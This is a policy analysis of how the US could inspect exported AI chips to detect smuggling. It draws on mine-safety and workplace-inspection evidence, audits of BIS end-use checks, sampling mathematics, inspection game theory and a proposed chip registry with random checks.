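American law requires at least four full inspections of every underground coal mine each year, and MSHA made additional spot inspections at Upper Big Branch under a provision for mines with a high risk from gas. Power Magazine quotes the agency's finding that in the year before the explosion it issued more "104(d) orders" there than at any other coal mine. These orders are for violations that the operator had no excuse for, and they require miners to leave the affected area until the operator fixes the problem.

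The explosion began when a cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays ignited a pocket of methane. The flame reached coal dust that had built up through the mine, and the dust carried the explosion to miners as far as 5,000 feet away. Sharp bits, working sprays and enough rock dust (a powder that keeps coal dust from burning) would have prevented or contained the disaster. The state governor's independent panel called it "a failure of basic coal mine safety practices" (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011, *Upper Big Branch*).

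MSHA interviewed 269 people and reviewed about 88,000 pages of documents to find out why these conditions had persisted through so many inspections. When inspectors arrived, security guards radioed the mine office, and dispatchers passed the warning underground and tracked the inspectors' movements. Crews could then fix or hide hazards, stop production, or send more air to the area the inspectors were about to enter. Giving advance notice of an inspection is illegal, and in October 2011 a federal court convicted the mine's former head of security of lying to investigators about the practice, after evidence that he had told guards to give the warnings.

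The company also kept two sets of books. The law requires mines to list every hazard in an examination book, which inspectors use to decide where to look. Managers recorded some hazards only in a separate production and maintenance book that inspectors never saw. Safety+Health's *MSHA* reports that keeping a second book is legal but leaving hazards out of the official one is not, and that an MSHA official cited three dates when hazards were left out. The mine also had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company reported.

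Miners could have reported hazards that inspectors missed, but managers had told them that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. MSHA's anonymous hotline received no complaints about underground conditions for about four years. After a foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, someone overheard the company's president threatening to get rid of the whole crew.

MSHA (2012), an internal review of the agency's enforcement at the mine, also emphasised what the operator had concealed. MSHA had an interest in stressing the deception, since its own inspectors had been in the mine repeatedly, but the conviction and the second set of books support its account. Still, concealment can't explain everything. Coal dust that had built up over weeks and months is hard to hide at short notice, and even the official examination book listed hazards that the company had left uncorrected.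 Inspectors had also seen enough to issue all those orders.

The consequences of being caught evidently did not change how the company ran the mine. After the explosion, MSHA cited 12 violations that had contributed to it and 357 that had not, and classed nine of the 12 as "flagrant", the category that allows the highest penalties. But for managers making decisions before April 2010, a stoppage meant lost coal that day, and their treatment of foremen suggests they knew this very well. An inspector's order was a problem they had already got through many times.

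The warning system also explains why extra visits added so little. More visits help most when each one is a new chance to notice what the last one missed. If an inspector has a 30% chance of catching a violation on each visit, and the visits are independent, five visits will catch it 83% of the time. If instead 70% of violators have a warning system that always works, and inspectors always catch the other 30%, five visits to each violator will catch the same 30% as one visit. An agency that saw only the results of single visits could not tell these two situations apart.

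### Which of these conditions hold for AI chips

The California and Norwegian inspectors mostly dealt with firms that had a fixed address, stayed in business and could afford to fix problems. Some firms probably hadn't understood the rules, and Levine mentions that one way a visit could improve safety is by giving the firm information. Parts of the chip trade are similar. A reseller may check its customers carelessly, or a data centre may keep muddled records of serial numbers, and a visit followed by a credible threat could improve both.

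These findings apply poorly to smugglers, who already know the rules, would have to give up their profit to comply, and can't easily retrieve chips that have reached a forbidden buyer. A front company that closes after three shipments won't be there for a second inspection, so it can't show the improvement that Telle measured a year after an audit. The Norwegian agency also built its list of importers from customs records, so its results leave out anyone who smuggled the goods in.

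Advance notice would weaken inspections more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A data centre could stop a forbidden training run within minutes of a warning and restart it once the inspector had gone, much as the mine could halt production. More announced visits would reduce the violator's computing time somewhat but reveal little. Even an announced visit could expose missing hardware if the inspector can tell a working server from a dummy, because a company that has sent 500 refrigerator-sized servers to China cannot bring them back in a week. Prosecutors in the American case allege that smugglers displayed dummies. An inspector who accepted them once would probably have accepted them on every later visit.

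Of these conditions, governments have the most control over follow-up. If a failed check leads only to a request for better paperwork, a chip buyer can wait to see whether anyone comes, as Telle thinks the Norwegian importers did. More visits would then lead to more requests for paperwork, but not necessarily to fewer violations.

BIS could in principle run an experiment on chip inspections. It could choose some of its end-use checks by lottery from a list of eligible buyers, then compare how many chips the checked and unchecked buyers later diverted. Diversion would be hard to measure, though, because nobody has a record of it equivalent to the compensation claims that Levine and his colleagues had for both inspected and uninspected firms. The sample may also be too small. The federal OSHA study had more than 13,000 workplaces with unusually high injury rates and still fell just short of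 a clear result.

### When there is almost no inspection to begin with

Supporters of more chip inspections can fairly reply that the Gujarat result comes from a very different starting point. The regulator there was already visiting the plants it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year, so extra visits spread at random across the treatment group probably had less left to uncover. Few buyers of AI chips have ever been inspected, so the first extra visits could go to the largest and most suspicious of them, and each visit might find a great deal.

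The Norwegian figures give this some support. When officials began visiting importers that they had barely checked before, they found violations at more than half. An audit in the previous year was associated with a violation rate 15 percentage points lower, and audits in both of the previous two years with a rate 23 points lower. The second audit therefore seems to have added about half as much as the first, though the comparison is rough because the 15-point figure includes some firms that had also been audited twice. Early visits would also teach inspectors what evasion looks like and which middlemen appear repeatedly.

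The argument for more frequent inspection is stronger for catching violators than for deterring them. In the earlier invented example, doubling the visits doubled the number of cases but raised a violator's chance of facing a consequence only from 1.4% to 2.9%. At the maximum civil penalty, that would deter smugglers who expected a profit below about 6%, compared with 3% before. A smuggler who expected to make 50% would carry on until the risk reached 20%, about 14 times the original figure. The importers' failure to react to the Norwegian letter is at least consistent with this, since a very small risk can increase greatly and still be too low to worry about.

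Spreading the new visits evenly may therefore waste much of their deterrent effect. In the same example, the extra visits that raise every listed site's risk from 1.4% to 2.9% could instead raise it to 20% for about 8% of the sites. Smugglers would move their business to the other 92% if they could, so the targeted sites would have to be buyers or routes that are hard to replace.

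## How US end-use checks work, from selection to penalty

Extra visits help only if officials carry them out properly and act on the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inspects foreign buyers mainly through end-use checks, in which US officials visit a company abroad to find out whether it is a genuine business and what it has done with an American export. They can do this before shipment (a pre-license check) or afterwards (a post-shipment verification). BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for the fiscal year ending September 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before shipment. In the other 97%, a buyer who intended to divert the goods could already have received them.

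### Choosing a buyer and visiting it

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) divides a check into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. Export compliance specialists at BIS do the targeting. They search shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations, and a supervisor approves their choices. They can pick shipments that needed no licence as well as those that did. They also try to get documents from the exporter, such as the licence and its conditions, the invoice and a technical description of the product, so that the visiting officer knows what should be there.

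The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date with the help of the US embassy. American officials can't enter a building in another country without permission, so some notice is hard to avoid. The notice also gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare, as the guards' radio calls did for the crews at Upper Big Branch.

An export control officer, a BIS employee stationed at an embassy or consulate, usually makes the visit. The officer checks whether the company is what it claims to be, whether it received the goods, and whether it has used them up or sent them elsewhere, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Each officer covers one country and the region around it. For countries outside those regions, BIS sends a "Sentinel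 team" of two agents from the United States, who usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, or five or six per working day, including travel between sites. At that pace, a team could confirm that an office exists and has a particular machine in it, but it probably couldn't examine a hall containing thousands of chips.

Where the officers are stationed affects which buyers receive a visit. The subcommittee's staff found that four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia, a suspected route for goods to Russia, were nearly 12 times higher in 2023 than in 2021. BIS carried out five checks there in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 combined, and none in neighbouring Georgia, another suspected route.

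### Ratings, lists and penalties

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings. The specialist enters the results in BIS's case-management system, ideally within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating.

| Rating | Meaning | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the item as the licence and the export rules require | Nothing |
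| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorised use | The specialist puts the buyer on the Watch List and opens an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | The specialist puts the buyer on the Watch List and considers nominating it for the Unverified List |

BIS keeps an internal Watch List of parties whose licence applications need extra scrutiny, because it doesn't have enough staff to examine every application in detail. The list has no direct effect on smugglers who never apply for a licence. The Unverified List is public and names foreign parties whose legitimacy US officials could not confirm through an end-use check. Sales to those parties face tighter restrictions.

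BIS may go further and add a buyer to the Entity List, which names parties that the government reasonably believes are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. All three lists identify parties by name, so an owner can avoid them for a while by registering a new company.

An investigative lead is a preliminary inquiry into whether somebody broke the rules and whether BIS should open a criminal or administrative case. According to the subcommittee's staff, after an unfavourable check, agents from the nearest field office visit the American seller to find out what it knew about the buyer. If the seller knew of the violation, it risks a larger fine. BIS can also fine a seller that did not know, but an official told the staff that in such cases the agency would explain the violation and tell the company to be more careful.

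Few checks lead quickly to a penalty, because investigating and closing a case generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases concerning Russia or Belarus in the period covered by the Inspector General's May audit but had closed only seven of them. That was too few for the auditors to judge how well BIS prosecutes violations.

In fiscal 2025 BIS issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, which brought in $108 million in civil penalties. Warning letters were much more common than fines, and Telle suspected that a similar practice had weakened the threat of audits in Norway. BIS investigations also led to 65 criminal convictions, though these include a man who conspired to distribute heroin and fentanyl and another who filed false export papers for a stolen-vehicle ring. The totals don't separate cases that began with an end-use check from those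 that began with a tip or a border seizure.

### What unverified and favourable ratings mean

An unverified rating leaves open whether the buyer broke the rules. The buyer may have refused to cooperate or kept the officer out of part of the building, or the officer may have been unable to find the company or establish what happened to the goods. A legitimate firm that has moved offices could receive this rating, and so could a front company that closed after passing on a consignment of servers. The front company's old address may hold no evidence to support an unfavourable rating. Counting only the unfavourable checks as detections would therefore leave out some serious violations, but adding all the unverified ones would include some innocent firms.

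A favourable rating means that the officer detected no violation, so its reliability depends on how well officers recognise violations. Suppose that 20 of every 100 buyers they visit have diverted their goods, leaving aside unverified ratings. Officers who recognise half of the diversions will give 10 unfavourable ratings and 90 favourable ones, of which 10 are wrong. Officers who recognise only one diversion in ten will give 98 favourable ratings, of which 18 are wrong, so compliance appears higher when officers miss more diversions.

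The rating also applies only to one export on the day of the check. A buyer can show an officer a full rack of servers in March and sell them in June. The share of favourable ratings is not representative of buyers in general, because specialists choose targets that look risky and may miss smugglers who know how to look ordinary.

BIS officials told the subcommittee's staff that about 25% of checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. The figure would be more informative if BIS separated the two, since an unfavourable rating indicates a violation and an unverified rating indicates that the check failed.

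### Checks on goods that might reach Russia

The May audit does give the ratings separately, for checks relating to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The United States imposed strict controls on both countries in February 2022, and BIS's policy was then to refuse licences for the restricted goods. Specialists therefore concentrated on shipments to other countries from which a buyer might send the goods on to Russia or Belarus.

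Officers made 676 of these checks. BIS rated 544 of them favourable (80%), 38 unfavourable (6%) and 94 unverified (14%). The total depends on which checks are counted. The auditors included only those that BIS's system identified as primarily about Russia or Belarus, while the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations gives a total of 1,304 checks related to diversion to Russia over the same two years.

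BIS told the auditors that the checks were effective because almost 20% had a result other than favourable. This is some evidence that specialists were finding suspicious buyers. But the officer could not complete the check in 94 of those 132 cases, so BIS had signs of a violation in only 6% of all checks. We can't work out a detection rate from either percentage without knowing how many violators received a favourable rating or were never visited.

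More encouragingly, the number of checks nearly tripled, from 174 in fiscal 2022 to 502 in fiscal 2023, while the share rated unfavourable or unverified rose slightly, from 18% to 20%. If specialists had already been visiting the most suspicious buyers, that share should have fallen as they moved on to less suspicious ones. Many suspicious buyers therefore seem to have remained unvisited after the first year, though diversion to Russia may also have increased in the second.

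The auditors examined in detail all 132 checks that BIS had rated unfavourable or unverified, plus 25 favourable ones that they picked themselves. For 111 of these 157 checks, or 71%, the case-management system lacked shipping records or other evidence. Specialists later supplied additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven checks they could find no supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. The 71% figure doesn't necessarily apply to all 676 checks, because the auditors did not draw a random sample. But the missing evidence does mean that supervisors often decided the final rating without seeing the photographs, emails or shipping papers behind it.

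Specialists also failed to follow up on 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. They had opened investigative leads for the other 31 (82%), close to the 0.8 follow-up rate assumed in the earlier invented example. A lead only starts an investigation, so the proportion of violators who face a consequence must be lower.

The record on unverified checks was much worse. BIS told the auditors that a buyer should go on the Watch List within days of a check closing. Specialists added the buyer promptly after 26 of the 94 checks. They took at least 60 days after another 53, and had not added the buyer at all after the other 15. The longest delay was 706 days, during which the buyer could have applied for licences without the extra scrutiny. Some 19 buyers went on the list only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the delays on the heavy workload that followed the new sanctions.

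Only eight of the 94 unverified checks put a buyer on the Unverified List. Nomination is optional, but specialists admitted that they should have nominated the buyers in 19 of the other 86 cases. One company had not answered requests for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposed to go. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover.

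The auditors also criticised specialists for using different methods to choose targets and for searching millions of shipping records by hand. They concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure how successfully end-use checks contribute" to compliance, partly because its software cannot analyse trends. A 2020 audit had already found inconsistent targeting and checks left open for years. BIS agreed at the time to write standard procedures, but its guides explained only how to enter data.

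BIS accepted four of the six recommendations in the May audit, including those for written procedures, staff training and controls to make supervisors confirm that follow-up has happened. It rejected a recommendation to study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools, saying it was already introducing such tools as money allowed. The auditors accepted this explanation and treated the recommendation as implemented.

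The other disagreement is unresolved. The auditors wanted BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check to reduce the risk sufficiently. BIS replied that "an arbitrary number" would push staff to rush their checks to meet a target. That worry is reasonable, since a hurried visit can't reveal much. But the auditors had asked for an assessment of how many checks the risk requires, and they pointed out that BIS already sets yearly targets for end-use checks. Without such an assessment, neither BIS nor Congress can tell whether 1,840 checks a year is nearly enough or far too few.

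### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 of them while American companies sent 9,349,553 exports there, or about one verification for every 14,600 exports. The yearly number fell from 84 in 2020 to 62 in 2022, then rose to 238 in 2023 and fell to 174 in 2024.

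BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the May audit, and its objection is fair. Other agencies regulate many exports, and goods such as farm products don't need a national-security inspection. One visit might also cover goods from several shipments. The chance that BIS checks a sensitive export must therefore be higher than 0.007%, but neither audit gives the number of sensitive exports needed to calculate it.

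No one can use these figures to work out how often BIS catches diverted AI chips, because both audits cover goods of every kind and do not count AI chips separately. The chip rules came in October 2022, at the start of fiscal 2023, and 230 of the 642 verifications date from earlier fiscal years. The audits are better evidence of how BIS handles a check once it has chosen one, since specialists presumably use the same system and procedures for servers as for other goods.

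That handling was poor. The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications, or 15%, were still open in the system months or years after BIS had approved them. Officers had never carried out 23 of these. The goods involved were worth about $1.75 million, roughly the price of three of the servers in the Taiwanese smuggling case. The description of the goods is withheld from the public version of the audit.

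Officers had carried out most of the other 76 checks, but the specialists had not finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favourable result and five after an unfavourable or unverified one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight of those for at least two years. Finding a problem on site brought no benefit while the result waited to be processed. Because of the backlog, specialists had failed to open investigative leads for five checks and to add Chinese parties to the Watch List for 13.

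BIS's managers did not know about the overdue checks until the auditors told them. The case-management software can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open each record to find late checks. BIS has no plans to add reminders, because it intends to overhaul its systems. After hearing from the auditors, it marked the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny before any future exports. In the 13 Watch List cases, it listed the parties, opened leads or did both.

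The auditors recommended that supervisors track each check from approval to closure and report regularly to the head of enforcement on overdue checks and unfinished follow-up. BIS agreed to both recommendations. It disputed the wording of the main finding, that it had "not taken adequate action to enforce export controls" on China and Hong Kong, saying that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement and that it was correcting the previous administration's weaknesses. The auditors replied that the checks are BIS's primary way of verifying that buyers have not diverted exports. Both points can be true, because an agency may catch smugglers through informants and customs records even if its inspections work badly. The audit did not examine those other methods.

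### Staff and money

Some of these failures come from a shortage of staff. BIS had 11 export control officers abroad during the period covered by the May audit. In June 2025 it had 12 and planned to have 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), told a House committee in July that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas and asked for enough money to raise that number to 65 (*FY27 BIS Budget*).

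Officers abroad carried out about 88% of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 135 each if there were 12 officers all year. At that pace, 65 officers could complete nearly 8,800 a year. Officers who spent two days inspecting each data centre would complete far fewer, though each check might be more useful.

BIS's budget has grown by less than the agency requested. The whole agency received $191 million in fiscal 2025. It requested $303 million for 2026, but Congress gave it $235 million, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). It has requested $450 million for 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would provide $414.2 million, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

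Enforcement accounts for most of the requested growth. According to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), BIS had $87 million for enforcement in fiscal 2025. It had $122 million in 2026, and Kessler asked for $301 million for 2027, which would raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. He told the committee that enforcement officials already have "more cases and leads than they can handle".

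More officers abroad would add to that load, because each visit produces a report that a specialist must file and a supervisor must review. The 2027 request allows for this. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the request includes 57 more analysts for the office that selects end-use checks and handles the results, as well as 290 more special agents, who investigate cases. If BIS hired the officers before the analysts, the backlog of unfinished checks would probably grow.

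## Choosing which chips and sites to inspect, and when

Even with 65 officers abroad, BIS could examine only a small share of the chips that American companies export. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, the share of exports to China and Hong Kong that BIS selected for a post-shipment verification peaked at 0.0125% in fiscal 2023. A small sample can still expose a large diversion if inspectors choose it well, but it exposes much less if the owner can influence which chips they see or knows when they are coming.

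### How many chips to check

Suppose a company should have 10,000 chips but has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector picks a serial number at random and asks to see that chip. There is a 99% chance that the company still has it. Each further pick multiplies the chance of finding no missing chips by about 0.99, so that chance is still 37% after 100 picks and about 5% after 295.

Nuclear safeguards inspectors use a formula that reaches the same answer by starting from the missing items. A random sample of n chips from a stock of N has a chance n/N of including any particular chip. It therefore misses that chip with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all d diverted chips with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance β of missing all of them, they set that expression equal to β and solve for n:

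n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

With N = 10,000, d = 100 and β = 0.05, n is about 295. (The formula is an approximation, but the exact answer is 294.) The required sample depends heavily on how many chips are missing:

| Diverted chips out of 10,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 2,590 |
| 100 | about 295 |
| 1,000 | about 30 |

The sample size needed to detect missing chips depends much more on the share that is missing than on the size of the stock. If 10,000 chips are missing from a stock of a million, or 1%, a random sample of about 300 has roughly a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Random sampling therefore suits a government that mainly wants to stop somebody from assembling a large cluster, but it is a poor way to find a single stolen server.

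The formula also assumes that inspectors will recognise any diverted chip they select. If they recognise only 30% of the diverted chips they examine, they must divide the sample size by 0.3, which raises it from 295 to about 1,000. If only ten chips were diverted, they would need to check more than 8,600, and if only one was, checking all 10,000 would give them a 30% chance of finding it. If they recognise none, perhaps because they accept dummy servers as real, they will miss the diversion even if they check every chip.

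Dividing by 0.3 works only if the inspector has an independent chance of detecting each diverted chip she checks. If the same false label fools her every time, checking more chips with that label does not make detection more likely.

### When many chips share a site

Data centres hold many chips, and inspectors who travel to one will want to check several while they are there. The simple formula then doesn't apply, because it is valid only if they pick each chip from the whole stock.

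Suppose the 10,000 chips are in 100 data centres with 100 chips each, and the inspectors can check 300 chips. They could visit three randomly chosen sites and check everything, or visit every site and check three random chips at each. The number of chips is the same, but the results are very different:

| Plan | Chance of detection if one site has lost all its chips | Chance of detection if every site has lost one chip |
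|---|---|---|
| 3 sites, all 100 chips at each | 3% | 100% |
| 100 sites, 3 chips at each | 100% | 95% |

The second plan is much safer for an inspector who doesn't know how the missing chips are distributed, but it needs 97 more trips. A compromise is to sample in two stages, choosing sites first and then chips within each chosen site. Suppose k of M sites have diverted chips, inspectors visit m sites, and a visit to an offending site has a chance q of exposing it. The chance of missing every offending site is then about (1 − qm/M)^k. This is the earlier formula with sites in place of chips and q in place of the chance of recognition.

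The value of q depends on how much each offender has diverted. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) describes a hypothetical scheme in which smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy thousands of chips for it, send about 80% of them to China and rent out the rest. If a site should have 100 chips but has only 20, an inspector who checks two random serial numbers has a 96% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If ten of 100 sites were like this, visiting 27 sites and checking two chips at each would give a 95% chance of catching at least one offender. If only one site were like this, inspectors would have to visit 99 for the same chance, so two-stage sampling would save almost no travel.

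The inspector must also be the one who chooses the chips. If the operator picks the racks, it can show her the 20 chips that are left. Grunewald and Aird expect that BIS could inspect such a company and find no evidence of smuggling, because it would have working chips and paying customers. To choose for herself, she needs a list of the serial numbers that should be there.

Real sites also vary in size, so inspectors can make a site's chance of a visit proportional to the number of chips it is supposed to hold. A site with 5,000 chips would then be 50 times as likely to get a visit as a site with 100. If inspectors check the same number of chips on each visit, every chip in the country has the same chance of selection.

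### Random and targeted selection

Choosing inspections at random rather than by risk gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate across the whole list, except for violations that inspectors fail to recognise. It also prevents violators from escaping selection by looking respectable, but most visits go to innocent companies.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 data centres are breaking the rules, and a risk score places 30 of those 50 in its top 100. If inspectors could visit 100 sites and recognised every violation at the sites they visited, they would find 30 violators by visiting the top 100 and about five by choosing sites at random. But if the violators learned how the score worked and all but five of them stayed out of the top 100, the targeted visits would find only those five. The agency might conclude that violations had fallen by more than 80%, although all 50 sites were still breaking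 the rules.

The best evidence on how much targeting can achieve comes from the federal workplace-safety lottery described earlier. OSHA listed target workplaces using two-year-old injury rates, then chose among them at random, so Johnson and colleagues could see which kinds of workplace improved most after an inspection. They trained machine-learning models to predict this, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

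These are estimates of what OSHA would have achieved, since nobody has run the new system. But models that used only the data available to OSHA at the time produced similar gains, so hindsight doesn't explain the result. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) point out that a workplace with a bad record may no longer be dangerous, and that the most dangerous workplaces may not be the ones that improve most after an inspection. They also acknowledge concerns about fairness and transparency when an agency can't explain why a model picked a particular firm.

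BIS would find it hard to copy this method today. Its specialists choose targets by hand, and the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. A model trained on past end-use checks would mostly reproduce the specialists' past choices. A few years of partly random checks would provide better training data, as OSHA's lottery did.

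Targeting also fails if it relies on information that violators supply. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* criticises OSHA for targeting on injury rates alone, which sends inspectors to many firms that obey the rules and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. As a precaution, though, OSHA each year added to its target list some workplaces that had not answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates.

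Johnson and colleagues found no unusual cluster of employers reporting injury rates just below the cutoff, which would have suggested that employers were manipulating their figures to stay off the inspection list. Manipulation would have been difficult, because the cutoffs usually changed from year to year and employers didn't learn that they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. A chip smuggler has more reason to work out the criteria, and can register a new company with no record. The result therefore gives some support for using secret and changing criteria, but it doesn't show that smugglers would fail to get around them.

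Secrecy can also weaken deterrence. Workplaces just above the cutoff were about 31 percentage points more likely to be due an inspection than those just below it, yet those that were not inspected had no fewer injuries afterwards, as would be expected if they did not know their risk of inspection had risen. An agency could avoid this problem by publishing how often it inspects while keeping its criteria secret.

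Inspectors can also combine random and targeted selection by giving every site some chance of a visit and riskier sites a higher one. They can still estimate the overall violation rate if they know each site's chance of selection. In that estimate, a violator found at a site with a 1-in-50 chance counts as about 50 violators, while one found at a site that was certain to be visited counts as one. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for a similar purpose, to estimate how common noncompliance is.

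OSHA's lottery also shows a practical way to address BIS's worry that a fixed number of checks would make staff rush. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and the software drew that many workplaces at random, so staff controlled the pace but could not choose the easiest visits. An office that finished early asked for another draw.

### Why inspectors should be unpredictable

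Game theorists call this contest an inspection game, in which an inspector and a possible violator each try to anticipate what the other will do. Suppose an operator would gain $50 million from diverting its chips and lose $150 million if caught. If inspectors always came, the operator would obey, and the agency would be tempted to save money by cancelling the visits. Once it did, the operator would start diverting chips and the agency would have to resume the visits, so no predictable policy is stable.

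In the stable solution, inspectors visit at random, with a probability at which the operator gains nothing on average by cheating. That probability is G/(G + F), the threshold from Becker's calculation, which is 25% here. If the agency can credibly commit to a slightly higher probability, a risk-neutral operator will obey, and the agency needs only about a quarter of the visits that constant inspection would take. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes this as the ideal, because it leads a calculating violator to choose legal behaviour.

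The 25% figure assumes that a visit always exposes a violation and that punishment always follows. If inspectors recognised only half of violations, the chance of a visit would have to be 50%. Random visits can also be more likely at some sites than at others. At a smaller site where diversion would bring $10 million and the penalty is the same, a 6% chance of a visit is enough.

In the early 1960s Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed a game about when to inspect, in which the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods when a violation could occur. The simplest version has two weeks and one visit. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The operator can see whether the inspector has already come.

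An operator that waits through the first week can cheat safely in the second if the inspector has already visited. If she hasn't, the operator knows she will come in the second week, so it obeys. Let p be the chance that she visits in the first week. Her average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, against an operator that cheats immediately, and −p against one that waits. These are equal when p is one-third. At any other value, the operator could choose the response that leaves her worse off. She should therefore visit in the first week with probability one-third and otherwise wait until the second.

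The prospect of a visit deters cheating, but that effect ends once the visit is made. If an agency has a fixed number of visits for the year and completes them by June, anyone who knows this can cheat safely until January. The agency could reduce this problem by keeping some visits in reserve and choosing their dates at random.

An inspector also has to interpret ambiguous evidence, such as a missing server that might be away for repair. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The inspector decides how suspicious the evidence must be before she raises an alarm, knowing that a violator will choose the violation that looks most innocent.

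### What happens on days without monitoring

Air pollution monitoring in the United States offers evidence on what happens when inspections are predictable. Under the Clean Air Act, many official monitors measure air quality only once every six days, on a schedule known in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that air quality in the same areas was significantly worse on days when the monitors were off.

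The pattern came from a temporary reduction in pollution on monitored days. It was strongest during high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which led Zou to suggest that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the places with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing or mining.

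Some monitors also miss days when they should be running. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of strategically timed shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Random inspection dates would not solve this problem if the people under inspection could postpone them.

Both findings apply to data centres. A company that expects a visit on the first Tuesday of every quarter can prepare to look compliant on only those four days a year. If companies can ask for a different week, inspectors should record each request, because the reasons given and the number of requests may be informative. The comparison is weaker for missing hardware, which is harder to put back for a day, so how much warning a company gets matters more than whether it gets any.

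### A chip registry with random checks

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposes that BIS inspect a random sample of exported AI chips. BIS would keep a registry of who owns each chip and draw the sample from it. As Grunewald and Aird describe the registry, anyone who exported controlled chips, re-exported them from another country or transferred them within one would have to report the chips' serial numbers and models, the new user and the building where the chips would be. CNAS would also require reports when chips are resold, destroyed or lost.

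Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers at random and tell the owners to submit those chips for inspection. It would be cheapest for owners to mail them to a nearby US Commercial Service office. The deadline would be short enough that a chip already in China or Russia could not easily get there in time. Staff would spend less than ten minutes per chip checking its identity, looking for tampering and confirming where the package came from, and would return the chip within a day or two. If a chip did not arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily block further exports.

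CNAS estimated in 2023 that about one million controlled chips were abroad, and set a goal of detecting the smuggling of 10,000, enough for a large training cluster. A 90% chance of selecting at least one smuggled chip requires ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000/1,000,000), or 229, checks. To have that chance in every six-month period, BIS would need about 460 checks a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If 10,000 were smuggled out of a stock of ten million, it would need about 4,600 a year, which CNAS rounds up to 5,000.

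CNAS describes this as 90% confidence that nobody has smuggled chips on such a scale. More precisely, if 10,000 chips were missing, the sample would include at least one of them 90% of the time. An official's conclusion from a clean sample should also depend on how likely she thought smuggling on that scale was beforehand. A clean sample should lower an estimate of 50% to 9%, but an estimate of 90% only to about 47%.

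Smaller diversions would usually go unnoticed. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would contain 592 chips if each held eight, as a common Super Micro model does. With 229 checks in six months and a million chips in the registry, BIS would have about a 13% chance of selecting at least one of them.

The programme would be cheap because its main costs barely rise with the number of checks. CNAS budgets $9.9 million a year for 33 staff, about $900,000 for equipment and replacement chips, and $200 for each inspection. The total is $10.9 million for 500 checks and $11.8 million for 5,000, about a tenth of BIS's 2026 enforcement spending. A pilot that used BIS's existing officers could cost less than $1 million. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023), an earlier version of the proposal, put the cost of 5,000 checks at under $5 million.

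Owners would lose the use of a chip for a few days, but they already replace chips that break. CNAS estimates that about 100 in every 2,000 chips fail each year, whereas BIS would inspect one in every 2,000. Exporters would have to compile the reports, which Grunewald and Aird expect to take about one full-time employee per company. They also expect complaints about central monitoring. They respond that large businesses own almost all of these chips and that the United States already tracks some devices containing radioactive material.

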